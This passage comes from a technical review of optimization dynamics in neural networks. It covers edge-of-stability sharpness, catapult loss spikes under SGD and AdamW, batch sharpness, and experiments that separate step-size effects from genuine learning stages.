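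The boundary between the low and middle regimes depends on how long the runs last. For the MLP, it is at $h = 5\times10^{-5}$ with every optimizer. At that rate, 200,000 steps amount to 10 units of rescaled time, which is when the sharpness on the shared path is at its lowest. Runs with a smaller $h$ stop before they reach that minimum. If the runs had been twice as long, the boundary would have been at $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The fall and rise in sharpness are therefore successive periods on one path, and a run at a very low rate would go through both given enough steps.

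### Where the curves separate

Gradient descent separates from gradient flow before the edge of stability, because each step is straight while the flow path bends. Lee and Lee show that for plain gradient descent the difference is at most about $\eta S/2$ of the step, where $S$ is the sharpness. This bound is 1% when the sharpness is a hundredth of the stability threshold and 100% at the threshold. They also measured the angle between consecutive gradients, which stayed near zero until shortly before the edge and then grew rapidly, so it gives only a late warning.

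At the edge, the optimizer's memory matters as well as its effective rate. The sharpness settles at

$$S \approx \frac{2}{\eta\,Q(1)\,\Gamma},$$

where $\Gamma$ depends only on how the optimizer spreads each gradient over later steps. For plain SGD $\Gamma = 1$, which gives the usual $2/\eta$. For heavy-ball momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, $\Gamma = 1/19$, which gives the $3.8/\eta$ already quoted for Polyak momentum.

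The next table gives the effective rate at which four of the optimizers reached the edge in the MLP. The last column shows the formula's result for each rate.

| Optimizer | $\Gamma$ | $h$ at the edge boundary | Sharpness there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1 | 0.003 | 670 |
| Heavy ball, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.053 | 0.05 | 760 |
| Nesterov momentum, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.147 | 0.02 | 680 |
| Grokfast, 10° version | 5.28 | 0.0007 | 540 |

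The boundary learning rate varies about seventyfold across the ten optimizers, but the calculated sharpness only ranges from about 540 to 900. This fits Lee and Lee's view that the network and data determine the shared curve, while the optimizer determines where a run leaves it.

The table's last optimizer, Grokfast, passes gradients through two smoothing filters in a row. At its edge of stability, the weights move through 10° of a cycle per step, so one oscillation takes 36 steps instead of two. Checking whether the weights reverse direction at every step would miss this oscillation.

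The sweep also shows that progressive sharpening occurs only if the learning rate is low enough. If the learning rate is so high that the edge lies below the initial sharpness, the sharpness settles below its starting value.

### A rule for reading a sweep

The overlap supports the background section's test of repeating a run with smaller steps. In practice, the test can use three runs from the same weights, with learning rates $\eta$, $\eta/2$ and $\eta/4$. If an event's rescaled time converges to a fixed value as the learning rate shrinks, the event belongs to gradient flow. Otherwise, it depends on the step size.

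The rule comes from numerical analysis. Gradient descent is the simplest numerical method for solving the gradient flow equation, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites the classical result that its error is proportional to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small and the loss is smooth enough. Halving the step size should therefore halve the remaining gap. Berthier points out in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) that as $\eta$ goes to zero, the sharpness always stays below $2/\eta$, so the edge of stability never occurs in that limit.

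A made-up run shows how to apply the rule. Training starts near the saddle from the background section's example and escapes at about time 14, when the sharpness is 20. The sharpness then rises by 4 per unit of rescaled time until it reaches a maximum of 300. Gradient flow passes a second saddle, and the loss drops again at time 50.

| Event | Step, $\eta = 0.02$ | Rescaled time | Step, $\eta = 0.01$ | Rescaled time |
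|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from the first saddle | 698 | 13.95 | 1,388 | 13.88 |
| Sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ | 1,700 | 34 | 5,900 | 59 |
| Second drop in loss | uncertain | uncertain | about 5,000 | about 50 |

Gradient flow escapes the first saddle at time 13.82. The two runs escape 0.14 and 0.07 later, so the delay halves with the step size, as expected. The arrival at the edge of stability moves from 34 to 59. At $\eta = 0.005$, the sharpness never reaches the threshold of $2/\eta = 400$, so this event does not occur.

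The second drop is harder to classify. The run at $\eta = 0.02$ has left the gradient flow path at time 34, so its second drop could come early, late or never. The run at $\eta = 0.005$ shows that the drop is not a step-size event, because it also drops at about time 50, near step 10,000. Comparing only the other two runs could have suggested otherwise. A change in timing is therefore informative only while both runs are still below their thresholds. Otherwise, only runs with smaller steps can show whether the timing converges.

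Learning-rate schedules can also make an event falsely appear to depend on the step size. If the rate changes at step 1,000 in both runs, the change happens at different rescaled times, so the run with the smaller step size needs a proportionally longer schedule.

With the rule, we can answer only the first of the three questions in the background section. Lee and Lee's curves would overlap just as well whether or not the posterior switches between two regions at some critical sample size.

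### Falling and rising sharpness in a solvable network

Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, explain why sharpness would fall and then rise along the gradient flow path. They use the two-layer linear network from the catapult section, which they call the UV model, but give the single training example a positive label $y$ instead of zero.

For an input of length 1, let $N$ be the effective width, $f$ the output and $\lambda$ the curvature as before. (The effective width equals the actual width under the scaling used earlier.) The updates are

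$$f_{t+1}-y = (f_t-y)\left(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2 f_t(f_t-y)}{N}\right),$$

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \frac{4\eta f_t(f_t-y)}{N} + \frac{\eta^2\lambda_t(f_t-y)^2}{N}.$$

The middle term of the second equation is never positive when $y = 0$, but when the label $y$ is positive, the term is positive whenever the output lies between 0 and $y$.

If the output starts negative, the weights have to shrink before they can grow with the right signs, so the curvature falls. Training slows as it passes near the saddle where all weights are zero. Then the output grows towards $y$, the weights grow with it, and the curvature rises.

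All of this still happens as $\eta$ goes to zero. The middle term is proportional to $\eta$, so its total effect per unit of rescaled time doesn't depend on the step size. The last term is proportional to $\eta^2$, so its effect vanishes. By the reading rule, this fall in sharpness, the plateau and the progressive sharpening belong to gradient flow. A large step size can add a catapult at the start, which makes the sharpness fall further. The same account would explain why the loss in Lee and Lee's sweep hardly changed until the sharpness changed direction, although they didn't test for a saddle.

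Kalra and colleagues found some evidence for the mechanism in nonlinear networks. The total size of the weights fell and rose along with the sharpness. When they started the last layer's weights at zero, which makes the initial output zero, sharpness no longer fell early in training.

Whether a run shows all of these periods depends on its starting weights. Kalra and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With small initial weights, the sharpness fell, levelled off, rose and reached the edge of stability. With larger initial weights, the sharpness never reached the edge, even when the loss was below $10^{-5}$.

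The sharpness curve also depends on the parameterization, the rule for scaling a network's weights and outputs with its width. In the neural tangent parameterization, $N$ is the actual width. Changes in curvature are of order $1/N$, so a very wide network barely sharpens. In the maximal update parameterization, $N$ stays at 1 however wide the network is. A wide network then starts with an output near zero, where sharpening begins, so at small learning rates it skips the early fall in sharpness. An extra "stage" in a sharpness curve may therefore reflect only the scale of the initial weights.

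### Period doubling at larger step sizes

The curvature of the UV model's zero-loss solutions is never below $2y/\sqrt N$. The stability threshold falls to that value at the critical step size

$$\eta_c = \frac{\sqrt N}{y}.$$

Above $\eta_c$, every solution is unstable, as in the two-weight network with a target of 1 at step sizes above 1. Kalra and colleagues show where such runs can go. The two layers approach balance, and from then on the ratio $u = f/y$ follows the single equation

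$$u_{t+1} = u_t\,\bigl(1-a(u_t-1)\bigr)^2, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{\eta_c}.$$

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives the same equation from gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac14(x^2-1)^2$, with $u = x^2$, and calculates what happens at each value of $a$.

| Step size divided by $\eta_c$ | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | Loss falls at every step and $u$ settles at 1 |
| 0.83 to 1 | $u$ settles at 1, but the loss can rise on the way |
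| 1 to 1.236 | $u$ alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles of four values, then eight, sixteen and so on |
| 1.302 to 2 | Chaos, interrupted by ranges with regular cycles |
| Above 2 | Divergence from most starting points |

In the two-weight network, a step size of 1.1 makes the output alternate between 0.66 and 1.25 times the target. The sharpness alternates between 0.99 and 2.74, below and above the threshold of 1.82. The full UV model is less robust than the single equation. It diverged above about $1.6\,\eta_c$ in Kalra and colleagues' simulation.

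The boundaries in the table separate step sizes, like the boundaries between the lazy, catapult and divergent phases. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) similarly describes transitions that "belong to the optimizer map" and have the learning rate and the sharpness as parameters. If the learning rate rises during training, a run could cross several rows of the table, and the changes in its oscillations might look like successive stages.

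Hofmann's loss has two minima, at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes the chaotic path starting to hop between them near $a = 1.6$, which looks even more like a change of solution. The two minima are mirror images, so under a symmetric prior the posterior gives them equal mass at every sample size. Therefore, no critical sample size explains the hopping.

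Period doubling also occurs in larger linear networks, but it depends on the data. Kalra and colleagues found it in a two-layer linear network trained on 5,000 random examples. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network showed broad bands of sharpness values, slow fluctuations, and only traces of doubling at high learning rates. Random inputs also produced such bands when their variance was made as uneven across directions as that of natural images. The UV model is also limited in that its loss oscillates forever at the edge without falling, because there are no stable directions left in which to make progress.

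### Noise, long cycles and adaptive optimizers

Mini-batch noise can cause a gap between two curves even without any effect from sharpness. With the same batch size, a run at $\eta/2$ takes twice as many steps per unit of rescaled time, so it averages over twice as many random batches. In Kalra and colleagues' fully connected networks, mini-batch runs departed noticeably from full-batch training at batch sizes of about 128 in the standard parameterization and 512 in the maximal update one. Lee and Lee used a batch size of 4,096 to keep the noise low. With smaller batches, it would help to repeat each run with several random orderings of the data and check that the gap is larger than the spread across orderings.

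A sweep can wrongly suggest that cycles at the edge of stability don't depend on the step size, because their length in rescaled time doesn't contain $\eta$. When the first cycle starts is a better test. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models the edge with equations in which $\eta$ appears only in the threshold $2/\eta$, and the swings grow only while the sharpness is above that threshold. The first cycle therefore can't start until the sharpness crosses $2/\eta$, and that crossing moves when the step size changes.

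A loss curve that gradually becomes smoother may also look as if the network is settling into a new stage when only the oscillations are dying down. In Berthier's analysis, a formal derivation and not a proof, each cycle is short compared with the time the network takes to make lasting progress. But when only one direction is unstable, the size of the cycles changes as slowly as the network progresses.

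The reading rule is also harder to apply when a network departs from the gradient flow path before its sharpness reaches the threshold, as Cohen and colleagues found for a deep linear network and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. For such networks, curves at ordinary step sizes may fail to overlap even where training is stable, and only much smaller steps would show whether an event's timing converges.

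Lee and Lee's sweep covers one dataset and leaves out adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The stability of these optimizers depends on a Hessian rescaled to match each parameter's step size, and this rescaling changes during training. A single factor like $Q(1)$ can't put such runs on a common time scale, so we can't use Lee and Lee's overlap to predict how they will behave.

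## Loss spikes in mini-batch training and language-model pretraining

Most networks train on mini-batches, and their loss often spikes many times during a run. Comparing the full-batch sharpness with $2/\eta$ doesn't explain these spikes. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. The full-batch sharpness levelled off below $2/\eta$, at lower values for smaller batches, yet the loss still spiked as if the runs were close to instability.

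### Why the full-batch threshold fails

Each SGD step uses the gradient of one batch, and each batch has its own Hessian. For example, in a made-up network with two weights and two training examples, the first example's loss is $100w_1^2$ and the second's is $100w_2^2$, so each has curvature 200 in one direction and none in the other. The average loss, $50w_1^2+50w_2^2$, has a sharpness of 100, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to $\eta = 0.02$.

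With one example per step, a step on the first example multiplies $w_1$ by $1-200\eta$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. At $\eta = 0.012$ that factor is $-1.4$, so each weight grows in magnitude by 40% every time its example is used, and training diverges. Full-batch training converges quickly at the same step size because averaging the loss over the examples halves the curvature for each weight, which makes the factor $-0.2$.

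Oscillation isn't a reliable sign of instability either. Andreyev and Beneventano illustrate this with the loss $\tfrac12(x-a_i)^2$, where the $a_i$ are random numbers with variance 1. The curvature is 1 for every example, so the stability limit is $\eta = 2$. But SGD with one example per step never settles at a single value, because each example moves $x$ towards a different target. The variance of $x$ settles at $\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is about 0.05 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 1 at $\eta = 1$. The oscillation grows with the step size but stays bounded until $\eta$ reaches 2. They call this oscillation noise-driven, as opposed to the curvature-driven kind at the edge of stability.

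Even a measured quantity that sits at $2/\eta$ can mislead. Write $g_B$ for the gradient on batch $B$ and $H$ for the full-batch Hessian. The ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[g_B^\top H g_B\right]}{\|\nabla L\|^2}$$

is close to $2/\eta$ whenever the loss has stopped changing on average, because that is where the first- and second-order terms of the expected change cancel. In the example with random targets, averaging the numerator and the denominator over the wobble gives $1+(2-\eta)/\eta = 2/\eta$ at every stable step size, although the curvature is always 1. This ratio reveals that the loss is oscillating, but not why.

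### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano replace the full-batch Hessian with the Hessian $H_B$ of the batch that supplied the gradient. They define batch sharpness as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\|g_B\|^2\right]}.$$

To second order, a step on batch $B$ changes that batch's own loss by $-\eta\|g_B\|^2+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}g_B^\top H_B g_B$. This change averages to zero over all batches when batch sharpness equals $2/\eta$. In the two-weight network, batch sharpness is 200 everywhere, so it gives the correct limit of $\eta = 0.01$ for single-example steps.

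A step can raise the loss on its own batch even in a stable run, since later batches could reverse the increase. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore prove a separate result for when full-batch sharpness is below $2/\eta$. If batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ by more than a margin proportional to $\eta$, the average squared length of the batch gradients grows exponentially for as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

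The definition takes the two averages separately. Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, instead averages the ratio over batches, and the results can differ. Suppose half the batches have gradient length 1 and curvature 50 along the gradient, and the other half have length 3 and curvature 150. The first definition gives 140 and the second gives 100. If the threshold were 120, only the first value would exceed it, so whether the run counted as stable would depend on the definition used.

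In the image experiments, batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around $2/\eta$ at every batch size. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time and then either stayed level or fell. These experiments used plain SGD, mostly with squared error. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that with momentum, batch sharpness settles at $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones, where $\beta$ is the momentum parameter. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the two plateaus are at 20 and 380.

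### Restarting from a checkpoint

If noise and instability both cause oscillations, telling them apart requires an experiment. Beneventano describes one that needs only a checkpoint from an ordinary training run. Training continues from that checkpoint twice, once with the original settings and once with a slightly larger step or a slightly smaller batch. If the run was close to a stability boundary, the second continuation should catapult while the first does not. If only noise caused the oscillations, the second continuation should oscillate a little more and then settle.

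Andreyev and Beneventano raised the step size or shrank the batch at different points in training. These changes caused a catapult only after batch sharpness had reached $2/\eta$. The loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled near $2/\eta$ for the current step size. Full-batch sharpness had been below both the old and the new threshold, so one would not have predicted a catapult from it.

Catapults also occur at constant settings. Batch sharpness is an average over batches, but SGD uses one batch at each step. Andreyev and Beneventano attribute these catapults to occasional streaks of unusually sharp batches, which make several steps in a row overshoot. Batch sharpness jumps and then falls below the threshold. Progressive sharpening then raises it again, and the cycle repeats.

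### The gap between sharpness and the threshold

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why full-batch sharpness settles below $2/\eta$ under SGD. They add noise to the self-stabilization equations of Damian and colleagues, in which $x$ is the displacement along the top eigenvector and $y$ is the sharpness in excess of $2/\eta$. The first equation becomes

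$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t - \eta\zeta_t,$$

where $\zeta_t$ is the batch noise along the top eigenvector, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The second equation is the same as before on average, so the sharpness still stops changing when the average of $x^2$ reaches $2\alpha/\beta$. (Here $\alpha$ is again the rate of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ the strength of the push that opposes it.) The noise adds $\eta^2\sigma_u^2$ to the average of $x^2$ at each step, so the factor $(1+\eta y)^2$ has to remove the same amount:

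$$(1+\eta y)^2\,\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}+\eta^2\sigma_u^2 = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y \approx -\frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Noise keeps the oscillations going even when the sharpness is below the threshold, so they become large enough to stop progressive sharpening earlier than in full-batch training. Since the noise variance $\sigma_u^2$ is inversely proportional to batch size, doubling the batch size should halve the gap between the sharpness and the threshold.

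Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\eta = 0.01$, where the threshold is 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap between the mini-batch and full-batch sharpness shrank with batch size $b$ as $b^{-1.27}$, somewhat faster than the predicted $b^{-1}$.

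The formula assumes that $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the top eigenvector stay constant and that $x^2$ and $y$ are nearly uncorrelated. The predicted gap is also sensitive to how one measures $\alpha$, so the evidence supports the trend with batch size better than the absolute values.

The gap makes a sharpness plateau easier to misread. Someone who knows only the full-batch rule would expect the convolutional network's sharpness to level off at 200. Seeing it level off at 131, they could wrongly conclude that the plateau was unrelated to the step size. The level also depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the noise, which come from the data and the network, so it can't be calculated from $\eta$ alone.

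### Spikes in a single direction

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied individual spikes in *Catapults in SGD*. In the linear network, a catapult begins when the step size $\eta$ is too large for the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Each mini-batch has its own kernel and therefore its own critical step size, so a catapult should begin when SGD draws a batch whose critical step size is below $\eta$.

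In the simplest test, Zhu and colleagues used one example per step and set $\eta$ above the critical step size of only one training example. The loss spiked only on steps that used that example. They then trained a shallow network on 128 CIFAR-10 images with batches of 32. At a step size of 0.1, below every batch's critical step size, the loss fell without a spike. At 0.8, above the critical step size of some batches, the loss spiked many times. About 97% of the steps that raised the training loss used a batch whose critical step size was below $\eta$. In five-layer fully connected and convolutional networks, the shares were 96% and 95%.

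These percentages give the share of loss increases that coincided with a sharp batch, but not the share of sharp batches that occurred without one. On their own, they would be weak evidence if $\eta$ exceeded the critical value at most steps.

The stronger evidence is that the spikes occur in the part of the error along the kernel's top eigenvectors. Zhu and colleagues split the vector of training errors into its component along the top eigenvector and the remainder, which divides the squared-error loss into two corresponding parts. During SGD spikes, the loss from the top eigenvector shot up while the rest kept falling almost steadily. In full-batch catapults, the spike was within the top five eigenvectors. The kernel's largest eigenvalue dropped at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level in between, as the catapult mechanism predicts. Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern in fully connected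 and convolutional networks, a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer.

The split also explains why the loss can return to its earlier level within a few steps. The network keeps what it has learned in the other directions through the spike, and errors along the top eigenvector change faster than any others.

Smaller batches produced more catapults, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to greater variation in the kernel from batch to batch. They counted the steps on which $\eta$ exceeded the batch's critical value, up to the best validation result. This count also grows with the number of updates, so it doesn't show how much more likely a catapult becomes at each step. Zhu and colleagues also link catapults to feature learning, which would give the spikes a lasting effect on what the network learns.

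Engineers can also cause a series of spikes deliberately. In full-batch training, Zhu and colleagues waited for each catapult to lower the kernel's top eigenvalue, then raised the step size above the new critical value to trigger another. Under SGD, learning-rate schedules that repeatedly rise and fall had a similar effect, producing spikes as the rate rose. These spikes follow the schedule, and someone who saw only the loss curve could mistake them for regularly spaced stages.

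### Why spikes recur at random times

Gess and Heydecker's proof that spikes can recur, mentioned with the catapult model, also explains their timing. The network is the two-layer linear one with all labels equal to zero, but the inputs $s_i$ now differ, and SGD draws input $i$ with probability $p_i$ at each step. While the output $f$ is small compared with $\sqrt{N/\eta}$, where $N$ is the width, the curvature $\lambda$ hardly changes. Each step then multiplies the output by $1-\eta\lambda s_i^2$, so

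$$\log|f_t| \approx \log|f_0| + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\log\left|1-\eta\lambda s_{i_k}^2\right|.$$

The logarithm of the output is therefore a random walk. Gess and Heydecker show that its average change per step,

$$G = \sum_i p_i\log\left|1-\eta\lambda s_i^2\right|,$$

determines what happens. If $G$ is positive, a large spike is almost certain in a wide network. If $G$ is negative but some inputs still enlarge the output, a spike requires an unlucky run of draws. If no input enlarges the output, there can be no spike.

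In one of their examples, the inputs are 1 and 3, drawn with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the step size is 0.3, and the curvature is 4/3. The table also includes two lower curvatures for comparison.

| Curvature $\lambda$ | Factor for input 1 | Factor for input 3 | $G$ | Full-batch factor | Large spike under SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.60 | −2.60 | 0.076 | −0.68 | almost certain |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | −1.43 | −0.046 | −0.13 | possible but unlikely |
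| 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.89 | −0.19 | 0.12 | impossible |

Full-batch gradient descent would converge smoothly in all three rows. Gess and Heydecker give a dataset that shows the reverse, where full-batch training catapults while $G$ is negative for SGD.

The random walk explains the irregular timing. With a width of one million and an initial output of 1, a large spike requires an output of about 1,800. In the first row, the walk takes about 100 steps on average to reach that output, with a standard deviation of about 95 steps. Two runs that differ only in the order of the examples can therefore spike at very different times.

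In the second row, the probability of a large spike falls as a power of its size. The exponent $\vartheta$ is the positive solution of

$$\sum_i p_i\left|1-\eta\lambda s_i^2\right|^{\vartheta} = 1,$$

which is about 0.82 here, so the probability is roughly $1{,}800^{-0.82}$, or 1 in 500. Many rare events in large systems have probabilities that fall exponentially with the system's size and never occur in practice. A probability of 1 in 500 is small but not negligible. Gess and Heydecker add an informal argument for large networks, which they picture as many nearly independent channels. With 5,000 channels like the one in the second row, one would expect about ten spikes.

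Each large spike lowers $\lambda$, perhaps from the first row to the second, where another spike is still possible. In this model the curvature never rises again, so the spikes eventually stop. In the networks that Andreyev and Beneventano trained, progressive sharpening raises the curvature between catapults, so the catapults can continue.

All of this depends on finite steps, because as $\eta$ goes to zero with the data and curvature fixed, every factor $1-\eta\lambda s_i^2$ lies between 0 and 1, and no sequence of draws can make the output grow. Earlier large-deviation studies of SGD took this limit, in which the noise from many tiny steps occasionally adds up and carries a run over a barrier. The escape-time formula in the background section also describes noise-driven escape, so it doesn't apply to catapults, where the run escapes by overshooting.

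The posterior of this network has no matching transition either. With all labels at zero, the average loss is still a constant times $f^2$, so the earlier calculation for one example still applies. The order in which SGD draws the examples determines when a spike occurs, but the posterior doesn't depend on that order.

### Language-model pretraining

Language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the effective step can change while $\eta$ stays constant. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes large spikes to this rescaling. In small image experiments, it compares $2/\eta$ with the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian and with the curvature along the gradient. It distinguishes these spikes from the milder oscillations at the edge of stability, but says their exact relation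 is unclear.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive measurements in language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on every batch with its quadratic approximation and froze AdamW's rescaling. They then simulated 25 or 50 training steps on this approximation at several multiples of the actual learning rate, using the same sequence of batches each time.

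At first the simulation diverged at every learning rate because of negative curvature, although the real run was stable. In a direction with curvature $-c$, each step of gradient descent multiplies a displacement by $1+\eta c$, which is greater than 1 for any learning rate $\eta > 0$. Cai and colleagues call a checkpoint with weak negative curvature an "edge of convexity". After the warm-up at the start of training, the strongest negative curvature was typically less than a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. Because weak negative curvature is present through most of pretraining, finding it at a checkpoint is poor evidence that the network is about to leave a saddle and enter a new stage.

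Cai and colleagues next added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative part. In their leading example, the simulation then stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate used in training and diverged at 1.2 times. They count a checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverges is within 10% of the one used in training.

| Runs | Checkpoints at the edge of stability |
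|---|---|
| 104M, 344M and 787M models, three lowest peak rates | 54 of 90 |
| Same models, peak rates of 0.01 and above | 12 of 90 |
| 43M model, peak rate 0.002, before a cut | 8 of 9 in each run |
| Same runs, after a cut to 0.6, 0.45 or 0.3 of the peak | none |
| 43M model, peak rate 0.008, after a cut to 0.7 of the peak | 26 of 36 |
| Same cut, peak rate 0.004 | 7 of 36 |
| Same cut, peak rate 0.0005 | none of 36 |

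The edge of stability is thus common but far from universal. At peak learning rates of 0.01 and above, most runs were beyond it, with a learning rate well above the estimated limit. Even the runs with a peak of 0.0005 were at the edge for most of the time before the learning rate cut. A cut suddenly raises the stability threshold, and the curvature may take a long time to reach the new threshold or may never reach it.

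The results also varied with batch size. For most of the 43M model's training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, the simulation diverged at learning rates near the one actually used. At a batch size of 256, it stayed bounded at every rate tested from step 3,600 onwards. Cai and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and adjusted other settings too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

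According to the abstract, the edge of convexity is "always observed", but at the three lowest peak learning rates, only 79 of 90 checkpoints met the paper's criterion. The estimated limit also doesn't neatly separate good learning rates from bad ones. For the 787M model, the best peak rate was 0.0025. At that rate and the four higher ones, 44 of 50 checkpoints were beyond the edge, so at least four of the ten checkpoints at the best rate were beyond it.

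The simulation also tests something different from the checkpoint restart. Beneventano expects a small increase in the step size to make the real run catapult. Cai and colleagues look for a step size at which the quadratic diverges while the real run continues much as before. A language model can meet their criterion without a visible spike, so their results show that pretraining is often close to a stability limit, but not that any particular spike is a catapult.

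Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, changed the learning rate in real language-model runs. Muon is an optimizer that replaces each gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all 1, so it takes equally large steps in all of that matrix's directions. In models of 22 million and 130 million parameters, raising the rate at a checkpoint could increase the loss at first but lead to a lower validation loss at the end of the schedule. They also found that successive updates in models of up to a billion parameters were far from exact opposites, so looking for a reversal at every step would miss this form of the edge of stability. For AdamW, they cite a 2026 paper by Kalra and co-workers that reports similar behaviour in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

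### Telling spikes from stages

An observer who marks every steep drop in the loss as a stage will count ten stages in a run with ten catapults. That count would change with the batch size or the order of the data. Cutting the learning rate could end the catapults, and the smooth loss curve that follows could look like the end of a developmental period.

Splitting the error as Zhu and colleagues did would distinguish catapults from real bursts of learning. In this made-up run, a catapult comes first and the network acquires an ability later.

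| Moment | Total loss | Along the top eigenvector | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Peak of the spike | 3.00 | 2.03 | 0.97 |
| After the spike | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| After the new ability | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The loss drops by 2.02 from the peak, about seven times as much as the later drop of 0.28. But almost all of the first drop removes error that the spike had just added, and the rest of the loss only continues its slow decline. The later drop takes the loss to a new low. Comparing the loss before and after a spike is therefore a useful first check, and it requires only the loss curve. Splitting the loss into the part along the top eigenvector and the rest is harder to apply to language models, because the kernel has a row for every training example and output, and a new ability could also reduce the error along the top eigenvector.

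As a second check, if the batches around the spike had critical step sizes below $\eta$ and the kernel's top eigenvalue fell afterwards, a catapult is the likely cause. Batch sharpness near $2/\eta$ is weaker evidence because it can stay near that value for most of a run, including during any real stage that occurs in that time.

For a large model, the most practical test is to replay the run from a checkpoint shortly before the event, with the same settings but the batches in a different order. A catapult that depended on a streak of sharp batches should move or disappear. If the drop reflects a new ability, it should come after roughly the same amount of training in every replay. Pretraining usually uses each text only once, so the replays should shuffle the same texts within a short window. Otherwise a drop could move because the model had been trained on different texts.

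## Halving the step size at the edge of stability to see what changes

The tests described so far can identify a step-size event, but not whether it affects what a network learns. One way to find out is to split a run into two copies when it reaches the edge of stability and let only one continue there. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) did this with small image classifiers in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. Staying at the edge sped up learning on some training examples and slowed it on others.

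### One run, two step sizes

Kwag and colleagues trained their main network, which had two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons, to tell automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used full-batch gradient descent and squared error, with a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, for which the stability threshold is 200. They checked the sharpness every 32 steps and split the run into two branches when it first reached 200. One branch kept its step size and stayed at the edge. They halved the step size on the other, which doubled the threshold to 400, so the sharpness could rise again. That branch should have stayed close to gradient flow until its sharpness reached 400.

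Because full-batch training is deterministic, any difference between the branches comes from the step size. Kwag and colleagues compared the branches in rescaled time, repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and reported medians.

They followed four groups of 50 training images. The alignment in the table is the squared cosine of the angle between a group's gradient and $u$, the top eigenvector of the Hessian. It is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

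| Group | What it contains | Alignment early at the edge | Learns faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Images close to their class's average image | 0.02 | With the step halved |
| Boundary points | Images whose nearest neighbours are split evenly between the classes | 0.09 | With the step halved |
| Input-outliers | Typical images pushed far away from the other class | 0.68 | At the edge |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | At the edge |

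Kwag and colleagues created the input-outliers artificially by adding or subtracting three times the difference between the two classes' average images, which can produce pixel values that no real image has.

The input-outliers' alignment rose almost to 1 before the run reached the edge, while the boundary points' alignment stayed below 0.2. This fits *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023), which links progressive sharpening to small groups of outliers. On the branch that stayed at the edge, the input-outliers' alignment then fell and $u$ turned towards the boundary points. On the other branch, the input-outliers' alignment stayed high until the sharpness reached the new threshold.

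### Why the drift helps some examples

At the edge, the averaged path of training follows $-\nabla L - (\alpha/\beta)\nabla S$, where $S$ is the sharpness, $\alpha$ is the rate of progressive sharpening and $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$. The branch with the halved step follows only $-\nabla L$. If $\ell_k$ is the average loss of group $k$, the extra drift changes it at the rate

$$-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,Q_k, \qquad Q_k = \nabla\ell_k\cdot\nabla S .$$

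A group therefore gains from the edge when $Q_k$ is positive, which means that moving towards lower sharpness also lowers the group's loss.

The average of $Q$ over the whole training set is $\nabla L\cdot\nabla S = -\alpha$, which is negative during progressive sharpening, so some examples must lose, and together they lose more than the others gain.

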